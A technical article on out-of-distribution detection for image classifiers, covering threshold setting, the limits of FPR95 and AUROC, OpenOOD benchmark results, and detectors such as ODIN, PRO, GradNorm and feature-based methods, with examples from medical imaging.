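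If the detector may reject at most 5% of good images, with a 5% risk of exceeding that limit, the cut-off τ with 1,000 validation images is the 39th lowest score, which rejects 3.9% of good images on average. With 100 images, it is the second lowest, which rejects about 2% on average. A smaller validation set therefore requires a lower τ, which lets more OOD images through.

This guarantee covers false alarms but not missed OOD inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) likewise notes that in-distribution data are enough to control false alarms, but that balancing them against missed OOD inputs requires both in-distribution and OOD examples.

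It also assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same. Suppose a detector rejects 1% of car pictures and 9% of cat pictures. With equal numbers of each, it rejects 5% overall, as intended. If cats later make up 80% of the inputs, it rejects 7.4%, even though the detector and the pictures within each class are unchanged. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) raises this problem and, as its title suggests, favours a separate threshold for each class. Even a shift of one percentage point can produce many extra false alarms, since most inputs to a working system are in-distribution.

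Another approach sets the threshold using the classifier's mistakes in place of OOD images. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the threshold that best separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones also works for OOD detection. In every test, this threshold was higher than the best one for the OOD images, so it tended to reject too many images. The method needs labelled validation images on which the classifier makes enough mistakes, and a very accurate classifier may make too few.

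A deployed detector applies one τ to every input, but a benchmark may use several. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) objects that researchers often treat each OOD set as a separate problem with its own threshold. The objection applies fully to FPR95 when OOD images count as positive, because the threshold then depends on the OOD scores. When in-distribution images count as positive, τ is the same for every OOD set unless the researcher retunes ε for each one, as Liang and colleagues did.

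### Why a good FPR95 can give a poor alarm

ODIN's best-known result is an FPR95 of 4.3%. Suppose a system with this detector receives one million inputs, 1,000 of them OOD, and accepts 95% of the in-distribution ones.

| | In-distribution | OOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 949,050 | 43 | 949,093 |
| Rejected | 49,950 | 957 | 50,907 |
| Total | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches almost all of the OOD inputs, but only 957 of its 50,907 rejections (1.9%) are correct. Someone who investigates every rejection will find about 52 in-distribution inputs for each OOD one.

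Lowering FPR95 further would hardly increase the share of rejections that are correct. An FPR95 of 0% would add 43 correct rejections and raise the share to 1.96%. With the plain softmax score, whose FPR95 was 34.7% in the same test, the share is 1.3%. The false alarms come from the 5% of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects by design, and FPR95 is always measured at that 5% rate.

Write π for the share of inputs that are OOD, $r$ for the share of in-distribution inputs rejected, and $F$ for the share of OOD inputs accepted. The share of rejections that are right is

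$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + (1-\pi)r}$$

With $r$ = 5% and $F$ = 4.3%, it depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 95.0% |

Benchmarks often resemble the last row. Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", which was 4.7% in the headline test. It averages the two error rates, assuming that half the inputs are OOD. In the million-input example, the detector makes 49,993 mistakes, while a system that accepted everything would make only 1,000. Using the detector makes sense only if accepting an OOD input is at least 52 times as harmful as rejecting an in-distribution one.

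The detector looks much better as a filter than as an alarm, because OOD inputs fall from one in 1,000 of all inputs to about one in 22,000 of those it accepts. Rejecting 5% of good inputs may be tolerable if a rejection only means asking a user to take another photograph.

It is harder to tolerate when a person must examine each rejection. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (Sergin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies inspection images from hot steel rolling, where the system should flag unknown types of fault and log them for human review. At ten seconds per image, reviewing 50,907 rejections would take about 141 hours.

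For half of the rejections to be right when one input in 1,000 is OOD, the detector could reject only about 0.1% of in-distribution inputs, even if it still caught 957 of the OOD ones. It would probably catch fewer, because τ would have to be much lower. Finding out how many requires measuring the FPR when the detector accepts 99.9% of in-distribution inputs, instead of the 95% used for FPR95. This takes a lot of data, because only ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would fall below that threshold.

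AUROC doesn't solve the problem either, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), reports that some detectors ranked abnormal moments above normal ones quite well, but their scores were slow to cross the threshold set for deployment.

Another response is to adjust τ after deployment. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs led to false positive rates of 60% to 96% on OpenOOD. Their system uses experts' feedback to update τ while it runs, and in their experiments it kept the false positive rate at or below 5%. However, when OOD inputs are hard to recognise, the system has to reject more in-distribution inputs.

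### How OpenOOD tests a detector

A fair test needs separate data for training the classifier, choosing settings such as ε, and measuring the result. Liang and colleagues tuned on images from the test OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues call this an error that makes results too optimistic, and in OpenOOD v1.5 they require the OOD validation and test images to show different categories.

The benchmark has four versions, which differ in the data used to train the classifier:

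| Training data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
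| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, so experiments on it take less compute. Places365 contains images of scenes, and SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet categories that are not in ImageNet-1K. The Tiny ImageNet images used for tuning come from 20 categories that the test set excludes.

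For each detector, the software tries several settings on the validation images and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. It then tests that setting on every OOD set, so a detector uses the same ε for house numbers as for textures. On the CIFAR sets and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times and averaged the results.

The tuning images aren't fully separate from the test images. They show different things, but come from the same collections as one of the test sets. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from a far-OOD collection, which may favour settings that work on far-OOD images.

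The benchmark has also changed. The first version, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), defined near-OOD images as differing from the training data only in what they show, and far-OOD images as also differing clearly in style. It reported that detectors already scored above 99% on some older benchmarks, where further gains would mean little. Unlike version 1.5, it counted in-distribution images as positive, so the meaning of "FPR95 on OpenOOD" depends on the version.

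### ODIN's results on OpenOOD

The AUROC figures below, in per cent, are from Zhang and colleagues. The classifier is a ResNet-18, except for ImageNet-1K, where it is a ResNet-50. "Calibrated" means the softmax score with the mild temperature used for calibration. Neither this score nor the energy score uses input preprocessing.

| Training data | OOD group | Softmax | Calibrated | Energy | ODIN |
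|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

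On near-OOD images, ODIN does worse than the plain softmax score with all four training sets, by 0.4 to 5.2 points. On far-OOD images, it does better with three of the four, by 1.5 to 4.2 points. In the 2017 paper, by contrast, ODIN beat the softmax score almost everywhere, often by a wide margin.

ODIN does worse against the energy score, beating it in only one of the eight rows, by less than a point, and tying with it in another. On these tests, a user would gain almost nothing from the extra backward and forward pass.

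OpenOOD's narrow search for ε may partly explain ODIN's poor results, especially on CIFAR-10, but the table has no evidence that a wider search would restore the large gains reported in 2017.

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell even more. The version that combines several layers had reached 99.1% in the 2018 test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 tests, it averaged 73.9% on the far-OOD sets and 60.4% on the near-OOD sets. With ImageNet-1K and near-OOD images it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Its earlier success was probably due in large part to tuning on the OOD images it had to reject.

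*Generalized ODIN*, which trains a network with split confidence scores, kept some of its advantage. Its far-OOD AUROC was 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.7% on CIFAR-100, well above the softmax score's. On ImageNet-1K, it only matched the softmax score on far-OOD images and was about five points worse on near-OOD ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method performs best in every setting. Among the detectors they added to a standard ImageNet-1K classifier, ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer, had the best far-OOD result, at 95.7%. On CIFAR-10's far-OOD images, ASH reached only 78.5%, 12 points lower than detection using the softmax score. A detector's rank on one training set is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another.

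OpenOOD also tests whether detectors wrongly reject familiar objects that look different. In these "full-spectrum" tests, the in-distribution images include corrupted photographs, pictures in other artistic styles and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Adding these images lowered the softmax score's AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD. Most other detectors also lost more than ten points on near-OOD images.

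A threshold τ that rejects 5% of sharp, well-lit photographs will reject more than 5% once the camera lens gets dirty. Adding blurred and dim images to the validation set would lower τ and bring the rejection rate back down, but the detector would then accept more OOD images.

### New classes and new styles

The original ODIN paper already contained a warning about near-OOD images. Liang and colleagues split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random into 80 known and 20 unknown classes, trained networks on the 80 and used the other 20 as OOD data. All the images came from the same collection, so style and image quality gave the detector nothing to go on. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, first with the softmax score and then with ODIN:

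| Network | Cropped Tiny ImageNet | The 20 unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 72.9 → 22.7 | 84.1 → 81.1 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 71.3 → 46.7 | 80.4 → 78.3 |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 68.3 → 34.3 | 82.4 → 78.4 |

On the DenseNet, ODIN removed more than two thirds of the errors on cropped Tiny ImageNet images, but on the unknown classes it lowered the error rate by only 3 percentage points, from 84%. In the earlier example with a million inputs, a detector with an FPR95 of 81.1% would catch 189 of the 1,000 OOD inputs, and about one in 265 of the inputs it rejected would be OOD.

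Liang and colleagues expected this result. They used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much each OOD set differed from the training images. This statistic compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Detection tended to get worse as the difference shrank, and the 20 unknown classes were by far the closest to the training data. They put the main figures for this experiment in an appendix, while the abstract gives ODIN's headline result.

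Hsu and colleagues later separated the effect of new classes from the effect of new styles. They used DomainNet, which has larger images in 345 classes and in several styles, including photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on photographs of 173 classes, then used the other 172 classes as the new classes and the other styles as the new styles.

None of the detectors had OOD images for tuning. ODIN used the rule that chooses ε from in-distribution images alone, and the Mahalanobis detector gave every layer the same weight. The AUROC figures, in per cent, are averages over three training runs:

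| OOD images | New classes? | New style? | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Yes | No | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 |
| Sketches | No | Yes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| Sketches | Yes | Yes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 |
| Infographics | No | Yes | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| Infographics | Yes | Yes | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 |
| Quick drawings | No | Yes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 |
| Quick drawings | Yes | Yes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 |

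ODIN beats the softmax score in every row except the one without a new style, where it does worse. On photographs of new classes, ODIN rejected only 15.4% of the OOD images at the usual threshold, and the softmax score rejected 15.3%. The Mahalanobis detector did little better than guessing.

The subject of the quick drawings made almost no difference to ODIN's AUROC, which was 96.4% for familiar objects and 96.9% for new ones. At the usual threshold, ODIN rejected 79.9% of the drawings of familiar objects.

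Whether that is a success depends on the detector's purpose. Hsu and colleagues count a drawing of a known object as OOD, so rejecting it is correct. Zhang and colleagues would count it as in-distribution because its true label is on the classifier's list, so rejecting it would be a mistake. Rejection is sensible if the classifier can't recognise drawings but harmful if it can. Before choosing test data, a user should decide whether the detector ought to reject such drawings, because that determines whether 96.4% is an excellent result or a terrible one.

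### Flaws in the early test images

A detector can also succeed by using traces of how the OOD images were prepared. *CSI* (2020) reports that two of the sets released with ODIN, the shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, contain artefacts from incorrect resizing. Shrinking a photograph by dropping pixels without smoothing, for example, leaves jagged edges and false patterns. If the training images don't have these marks, a detector can use them to reject the OOD images regardless of what the images show.

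The *CSI* paper therefore tests on corrected versions of both sets, and OpenOOD v1.5 excludes the originals. Zhang and colleagues write that the artefacts are obvious and make detection trivial, and they criticise the pytorch-ood library for still including the two sets.

Many published results rely on these images. Half of the rows in the earlier comparison of temperature scaling with and without the preprocessing step use them, as do the Tiny ImageNet and LSUN results of Lee and colleagues. Hsu and colleagues also include them among their eight OOD sets. In those tests, the detectors may have been detecting bad resizing rather than unfamiliar objects.

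The flaw doesn't explain all of the results, though, because ODIN's headline result was on cropped Tiny ImageNet images, which the *CSI* paper doesn't criticise. The artefacts also didn't make the shrunken images easy for every detector. In the 2017 tests, both the softmax score and ODIN had a higher FPR95 on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images than on cropped ones. The cropped images have a different weakness as a test, since each shows only a small piece of a larger picture and so differs from the CIFAR images in composition as well as subject.

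Users who build their own test set can avoid this mistake by starting from full-size originals and running both kinds of image through the same code for resizing, cropping and compression.

A test set can also be biased against one detector. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images from 200 classes outside ImageNet-1K. According to Zhang and colleagues, its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 using the softmax score wrongly classified as in-distribution. Comparisons with other detectors on these images are therefore unfair to the softmax score.

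Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) found in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* that ODIN outperformed the softmax score on that dataset, with a best AUROC of 82.2%. ODIN also had the advantage of being tuned on ImageNet-O itself. Even so, the lowest FPR95 in their search, 76.9% with OOD images as the positive class, came from a setting with ε = 0.

### Tests in medicine and other recent results

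Medical imaging has both far-OOD and near-OOD inputs. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives examples of far-OOD inputs from eye clinics, where photographs of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, can end up among images of the retina. An image of a disease missing from the training data is near-OOD, and usually more dangerous, because it looks like any other scan from the same machine.

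Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) tested both situations on skin images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*. They trained a DenseNet on ISIC 2019, a collection of images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They held out two conditions, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, as unseen diseases. For images from other equipment, they used SD-198, whose images mostly come from ordinary cameras and phones. SD-198 covers 198 conditions, so many of its images probably show new diseases too.

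Besides the softmax score and ODIN, they tested a method of their own that searches eight layers of the network for unusual groups of activations. It uses a step of 0.2, far larger than ODIN's, which they chose because it reduced the softmax score to guessing. The AUROC figures, in per cent, are:

| OOD images | Softmax | ODIN | Activation search with large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.6 |
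| Vascular lesions | 73.2 | 65.3 | 40.4 |
| Other equipment | 74.4 | 74.5 | 91.0 |

On the unseen diseases, ODIN lowered AUROC by about 8 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that the preprocessing step blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another. They chose the settings for this test, a temperature of 5 and ε = 0.0002, on the images from other equipment, so another possible explanation is that the settings didn't transfer. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the temperature from that of the step.

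For the images from other equipment, they tuned ODIN on ISIC 2019 and got ε = 0, so the 74.5% in the table comes from temperature scaling alone. The activation search did far better on these images but worse than guessing on both unseen diseases. Similarly, ODIN on DomainNet detected new styles but missed new classes.

Kim and colleagues also compared skin tones. ODIN's AUROC on dermatofibroma was 86.3% for dark skin and 71.6% for light skin, but only ten of the images showed dark skin. They suspect that the detectors score images of dark skin as unusual because the training data contain so few of them. If so, the detectors would also wrongly reject more patients with dark skin whose diseases are in the training data. AUROC for OOD images doesn't measure this, so a clinic would need to check the rejection rate of in-distribution images separately for each group.

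Newer results are mixed. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) tested ImageNet classifiers, and its search over ODIN's settings ended at $T$ = 1 and ε = 0. Those values reduce ODIN to the softmax score, so neither of ODIN's two changes helped in this search. *Catalyst* (2026) lists an average FPR95 of about 29% for ODIN, roughly half that of the softmax score. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know which OOD images and settings produced it.

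Some newer detectors keep updating after deployment. The detector in *OODD* stores features of the inputs that look most OOD and compares later inputs with them. On CIFAR-100's far-OOD sets, it reached an AUROC of 93.6%, compared with 79.3% for ODIN. On the near-OOD sets, it reached 82.1%, compared with 79.9%. Because the stored features change, an input's score can depend on earlier inputs, and a τ set before deployment to reject 5% of good inputs may later reject more or fewer.

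Applied papers often test only on OOD inputs that are easy to detect. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a two-stage OOD detector on 50 brain scans and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. The paper acknowledges that the test is small and leaves AUROC, FPR95 and tests on harder images, such as brain CT and damaged scans, to future work.

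The reported false positive rate of 2% is one image out of 50. If that image was a good scan wrongly rejected, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. Among 999,000 good scans, the detector might reject anywhere from about 500 to more than 100,000.

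## Lowering confidence or reading the gradient instead

A detector can also perturb the image to lower confidence, whereas ODIN perturbs it to raise confidence. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) propose Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), which searches near each image for the lowest score because they observed that confidence falls more easily for OOD images than for in-distribution ones. PRO beats ODIN on most of their tests, which seems hard to reconcile with the larger in-distribution gradients that Liang and colleagues found.

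### Searching for the lowest score

PRO works with any score $g$ computed from the class probabilities. For an image $x_0$, the procedure is:

1. Compute $g(x_0)$ and record it.
2. Move every pixel value by ε against the sign of the gradient, which gives $x_t = x_{t-1} - \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x g(x_{t-1}))$.
3. Record the score of the changed image, and repeat from step 2 until there have been $K$ steps.
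4. Use the lowest of the $K+1$ recorded scores.

This search is nearly the same as an iterated attack, but it doesn't clip the image back to within a budget, so a pixel value can end up as far as $K\varepsilon$ from where it started. Keeping the minimum guards against overshooting. Chen and colleagues found that a large step raised the scores of many OOD images even though it followed the gradient downhill.

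They applied PRO to four scores: the softmax score with and without a temperature, the negative entropy $\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and generalised entropy (GEN), which is

$$g_{\text{GEN}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{\gamma}(1-p_j)^{\gamma}$$

over the $M$ largest probabilities. With γ = 0.1, their setting for CIFAR-10, a class with a probability of 10% contributes 0.79 to the sum and a class with only 0.1% still contributes 0.50. Unlikely classes therefore matter to the score, as they do at a high temperature.

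The listed setting for GEN on CIFAR-10 is five steps of size 0.001 on normalised pixel values. This takes six forward and five backward passes per image, while ODIN takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

### The argument from adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a network to the worst perturbation of each training image within a budget ρ. Suppose this keeps the average worst-case loss below some number $B$. Chen and colleagues assume that the top class is the true one, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the softmax score, $p_{\max}$. The average of the lowest log score within the budget is then above $-B$. Because the exponential function is convex, it follows that

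$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} p_{\max}(x+\delta)\Big] > e^{-B}$$

If $B$ is 0.5, for example, in-distribution images keep an average softmax score above 60.7% however the search moves them within the budget.

The assumption is unnecessary. The largest probability is never smaller than the true class's, so the bound also holds when the network misclassifies some images. A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only in-distribution images. Training neither prevents nor causes a fall in OOD scores, so the argument still depends on experiments.

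### Results from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Chen and colleagues used the OpenOOD benchmark, which counts OOD images as positive when it computes FPR95. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in per cent, averaged over six OOD sets, for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Standard network | Robustly trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 37.2 / 89.8 | 32.9 / 91.6 |
| ODIN | 63.8 / 86.3 | 68.7 / 78.8 |
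| GEN, no step | 41.0 / 90.3 | 42.9 / 92.1 |
| PRO with softmax score | 31.4 / 90.1 | 26.4 / 91.6 |
| PRO with GEN | 29.6 / 91.8 | 19.8 / 95.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.5 / 92.2 | 30.0 / 93.3 |

On the standard network, PRO clearly improves on the score it starts from, but nearest neighbours does slightly better with a single forward pass. On the robust network, PRO with GEN does much better than every other method.

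That second column shows the most favourable result among four robust CIFAR-10 networks. On the other three, which are in the paper's appendix, adding PRO to GEN raised AUROC by less than half a point. FPR95 got worse by 2.1 and 2.5 points on two of them and improved by 0.3 on the third. Chen and colleagues chose their robust networks mainly for accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, so the bound for adversarial training may not apply to them.

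With more classes, the gains shrink. The AUROC figures for standard networks, in per cent, are:

| Training data | OOD group | Softmax | PRO with softmax | GEN | PRO with GEN | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.5 |

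On CIFAR-100, the search adds about 0.1 points to GEN, and on ImageNet it makes GEN slightly worse. To explain this, Chen and colleagues applied the same step of 0.001 to networks with different numbers of classes. In-distribution scores moved more in networks with more classes, which removes the contrast that PRO relies on. For the temperature-scaled score on ImageNet, they list a single step of 0.00001, which barely changes the input.

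They also write that ODIN reduces far-OOD performance on all their ImageNet networks, but their table shows a higher far-OOD AUROC for ODIN than for the softmax score on three of the four, including the standard one. ODIN's weakness in that table is on near-OOD images.

### Does PRO contradict ODIN?

Liang and colleagues found larger gradients for in-distribution images, while Chen and colleagues found larger falls in score for OOD images. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities. In a classifier with two classes, let Δ be the gap between the logits and $p$ the larger probability at temperature $T$. Then

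$$\lVert \nabla_x \log p \rVert_1 = \frac{1-p}{T}\,\lVert \nabla_x \Delta \rVert_1, \qquad \lVert \nabla_x p \rVert_1 = p\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p \rVert_1$$

At $T = 1$, the factor $1-p$ almost vanishes for a confident prediction, an effect called saturation. At $T = 1000$, $p$ is close to 50% for every image, so saturation disappears. An invented pair of images shows how much this matters:

| | In-distribution | OOD |
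|---|---|---|
| Softmax score at $T = 1$ | 99.9% | 80% |
| Gradient norm of the logit gap | 2,000 | 800 |
| Gradient norm of the probability, $T = 1$ | 2.0 | 128 |
| Gradient norm of the log probability, $T = 1$ | 2.0 | 160 |
| Gradient norm of the log probability, $T = 1000$ | 1.0 | 0.4 |

For the same two images, the order of the gradient sizes agrees with Chen and colleagues at $T = 1$ and with Liang and colleagues at $T = 1000$. At $T = 1$, taking the logarithm makes the OOD gradient even larger relative to the in-distribution gradient, so the logarithm doesn't cause the reversal.

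*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* contains independent evidence of saturation. When the predicted class was used as the target, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's last-layer weights was smaller for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones. The paper's explanation is that training drives the loss towards zero on familiar data.

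The results also depend on which images are compared. Chen and colleagues plot score changes over all images, so their OOD group contains more low-confidence predictions, whose scores can change more. Liang and colleagues also compared images with equal scores, which largely removes that difference, and still found larger gradients for CIFAR-10 images, even at $T = 1$. OOD scores could therefore fall further on average, but less than in-distribution scores that start at the same value.

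That would reconcile the two measurements, but it would also make PRO useless. Suppose a step lowers every image's logit gap by exactly 1. A softmax score of 99.9% falls to 99.7%, and one of 80% falls to 59.5%. The second fall is over a hundred times larger, but the images keep the same ranking, so AUROC doesn't change. For PRO to improve the ranking, the scores of OOD images must tend to fall further than those of in-distribution images that started with similar scores. Liang and colleagues measured the reverse.

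PRO does improve the ranking, though with the plain softmax score on the standard CIFAR-10 network the average gain is only 0.2 points of AUROC. The temperature version is stronger evidence because it reached an AUROC of 91.5%, compared with 90.0% for the energy score, and its listed settings for CIFAR-10 include $T = 1000$, where saturation plays no part. Chen and colleagues don't list a result at the same temperature without the search, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but temperature alone can't resolve the conflict.

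Chen and colleagues suggest that ODIN fails on near-OOD images because it raises their false confidence, while the confidence of in-distribution images is already high and hardly changes. This explanation fits a preprocessing step at $T = 1$, but at ODIN's usual temperature of 1000, no image has a confidence close to 1.

The kind of OOD image seems to matter more. To a first approximation, ODIN adds a multiple of the gradient norm to the score and PRO subtracts one. If in-distribution images have the steeper gradients at a given score, adding should help, and if OOD images do, subtracting should. The appendix of Chen and colleagues has results for individual OOD sets that fit this well. The AUROC figures, in per cent, are for three networks trained on CIFAR-100:

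| Network | OOD images | Softmax | ODIN | PRO with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Handwritten digits | 76.1 | 83.8 | 73.3 |
| Standard | House numbers | 78.4 | 74.5 | 84.4 |
| Robust, LRR | Handwritten digits | 74.7 | 95.0 | 70.4 |
| Robust, LRR | House numbers | 78.9 | 66.3 | 81.4 |
| Robust, AugMix | Handwritten digits | 80.6 | 95.7 | 79.0 |
| Robust, AugMix | House numbers | 78.5 | 66.7 | 79.9 |

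On all three networks, ODIN improves detection of handwritten digits and worsens detection of house numbers, and PRO does the reverse. Both sets show digits, so the subject of the image doesn't determine which direction works. ODIN also changes the temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously.

It is unclear why the gradients differ in this way. Liang and colleagues plotted theirs on a DenseNet, with several OOD sets that OpenOOD doesn't use, including the two with resizing artefacts. Chen and colleagues used other networks and didn't plot gradient norms at equal scores. PRO also takes several steps, so its result depends on curvature as well as the initial slope. Measuring both directions on the same network, with images matched by score, would show how much of the conflict is real.

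### Random noise instead of a direction

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, treat ODIN and PRO as opposite ways of indirectly using the fact that OOD images have less stable scores than in-distribution images. Their detector, ROSS, measures stability with random noise, so it needs no gradient. It scores many noisy copies of an image, then takes the median score and the median distance of the scores from that median. If the median score is high, ROSS adds a bonus that grows as the median distance shrinks. It gives no bonus to images with a low median score, because some far-OOD images have steady but low scores.

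Instability is a weak signal by itself. With GEN as the underlying score on CIFAR-10, the spread alone had an average AUROC of 70.5%, compared with 83.7% for the median. The spread did better only on the house numbers set, at 78.2% against 76.3%.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also reports an unexpected success on house numbers. A score based on how consistent predictions stay under noise had an AUROC of 91.0%, against 89.0% for the softmax score, and did better in 39 of 42 runs. Since PRO also improves detection on house numbers, the scores of these images may be unusually easy to disturb. If so, testing on them makes stability-based detectors look better than they would on other images.

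### GradNorm

GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, leaves the image unchanged and uses the size of a gradient as the score. It first measures how far the class probabilities are from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It then computes the gradient of that divergence with respect to the last layer's weights. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

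For the weight that connects feature $h_i$ to class $j$, the derivative at $T = 1$ is $h_i(p_j - 1/N)$, where $N$ is the number of classes. The sum therefore splits into a product:

$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_j \Big|p_j - \frac{1}{N}\Big|\Big)$$

The left factor measures the size of the feature vector, and the right factor measures confidence. In the earlier three-class example, the cat photograph and the truck had identical probabilities, so the right factor is 1.02 for both. If the cat's features add up to 300 and the truck's to 120, GradNorm gives them scores of 306 and 122. Changing the temperature could not separate them.

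Computing this product takes one ordinary forward pass and no backpropagation. On ImageNet with a 101-layer ResNet, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7% over four OOD sets, compared with 71.0% for the energy score. Using the gradients of all the weights was slower and raised the FPR95 to 69.4%. The paper counts in-distribution images as positive.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that such methods succeed because of the two factors, not the gradient. On six small tasks that paired handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the confidence factor alone had an average AUROC of 93.5%, against 90.6% for GradNorm. The ranking reversed on ImageNet, where the product of the two factors had an AUROC of 86.3%, against 81.7% for the confidence factor alone and 74.7% for the feature factor alone. Feature size therefore helps on some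 data and hurts on others, but neither result justifies running a backward pass.

GradNorm's performance also depends on how the network was trained. In the ImageNet tests of Chen and colleagues, its far-OOD AUROC was 90.3% on the standard network, higher than any other detector's in their table. On a network trained with PixMix, which blends training images with artificial patterns, it fell to 72.3%.

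### Changing the features

Gu and colleagues' Gradient Short-Circuit changes the features instead of the pixels. It takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the late features and sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero. It then estimates the new logits from the gradient, without a second forward pass, and computes their energy score.

The method assumes that an OOD image's confidence often comes from a few features that happen to be large. Suppose the weights for "cat" are (3, 1, 1, 1). A cat image with features (1, 3, 3, 3) and a truck image with features (4, 0, 0, 0) both get a "cat" logit of 12. Removing the feature with the largest weight lowers the logit to 9 for the cat image and 0 for the truck image.

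When the features feed directly into a linear output layer, as penultimate features usually do, the gradient is the list of weights for the predicted class, and the estimate of the new logits is exact. The gradient is therefore the same for every image with that predicted label, which the paper's description obscures. A stored list of features to remove for each class could replace the backward pass. The method takes about twice as long as the baseline, and this change would avoid most of the extra time.

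The method's low FPR95 on CIFAR, given earlier, comes from OOD sets that include the shrunken LSUN images. The ImageNet results are less reliable. The tables for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 list figures identical to the second decimal for six of the older detectors, which two different networks would not produce. At least one set of baselines must be wrong, so the size of the improvement on ImageNet is unknown.

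Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, move features randomly, only in directions where the training features vary little. They score each image by how far its features move, which tends to be farther for images with large components in those directions. This score therefore resembles the remainder that ViM uses.

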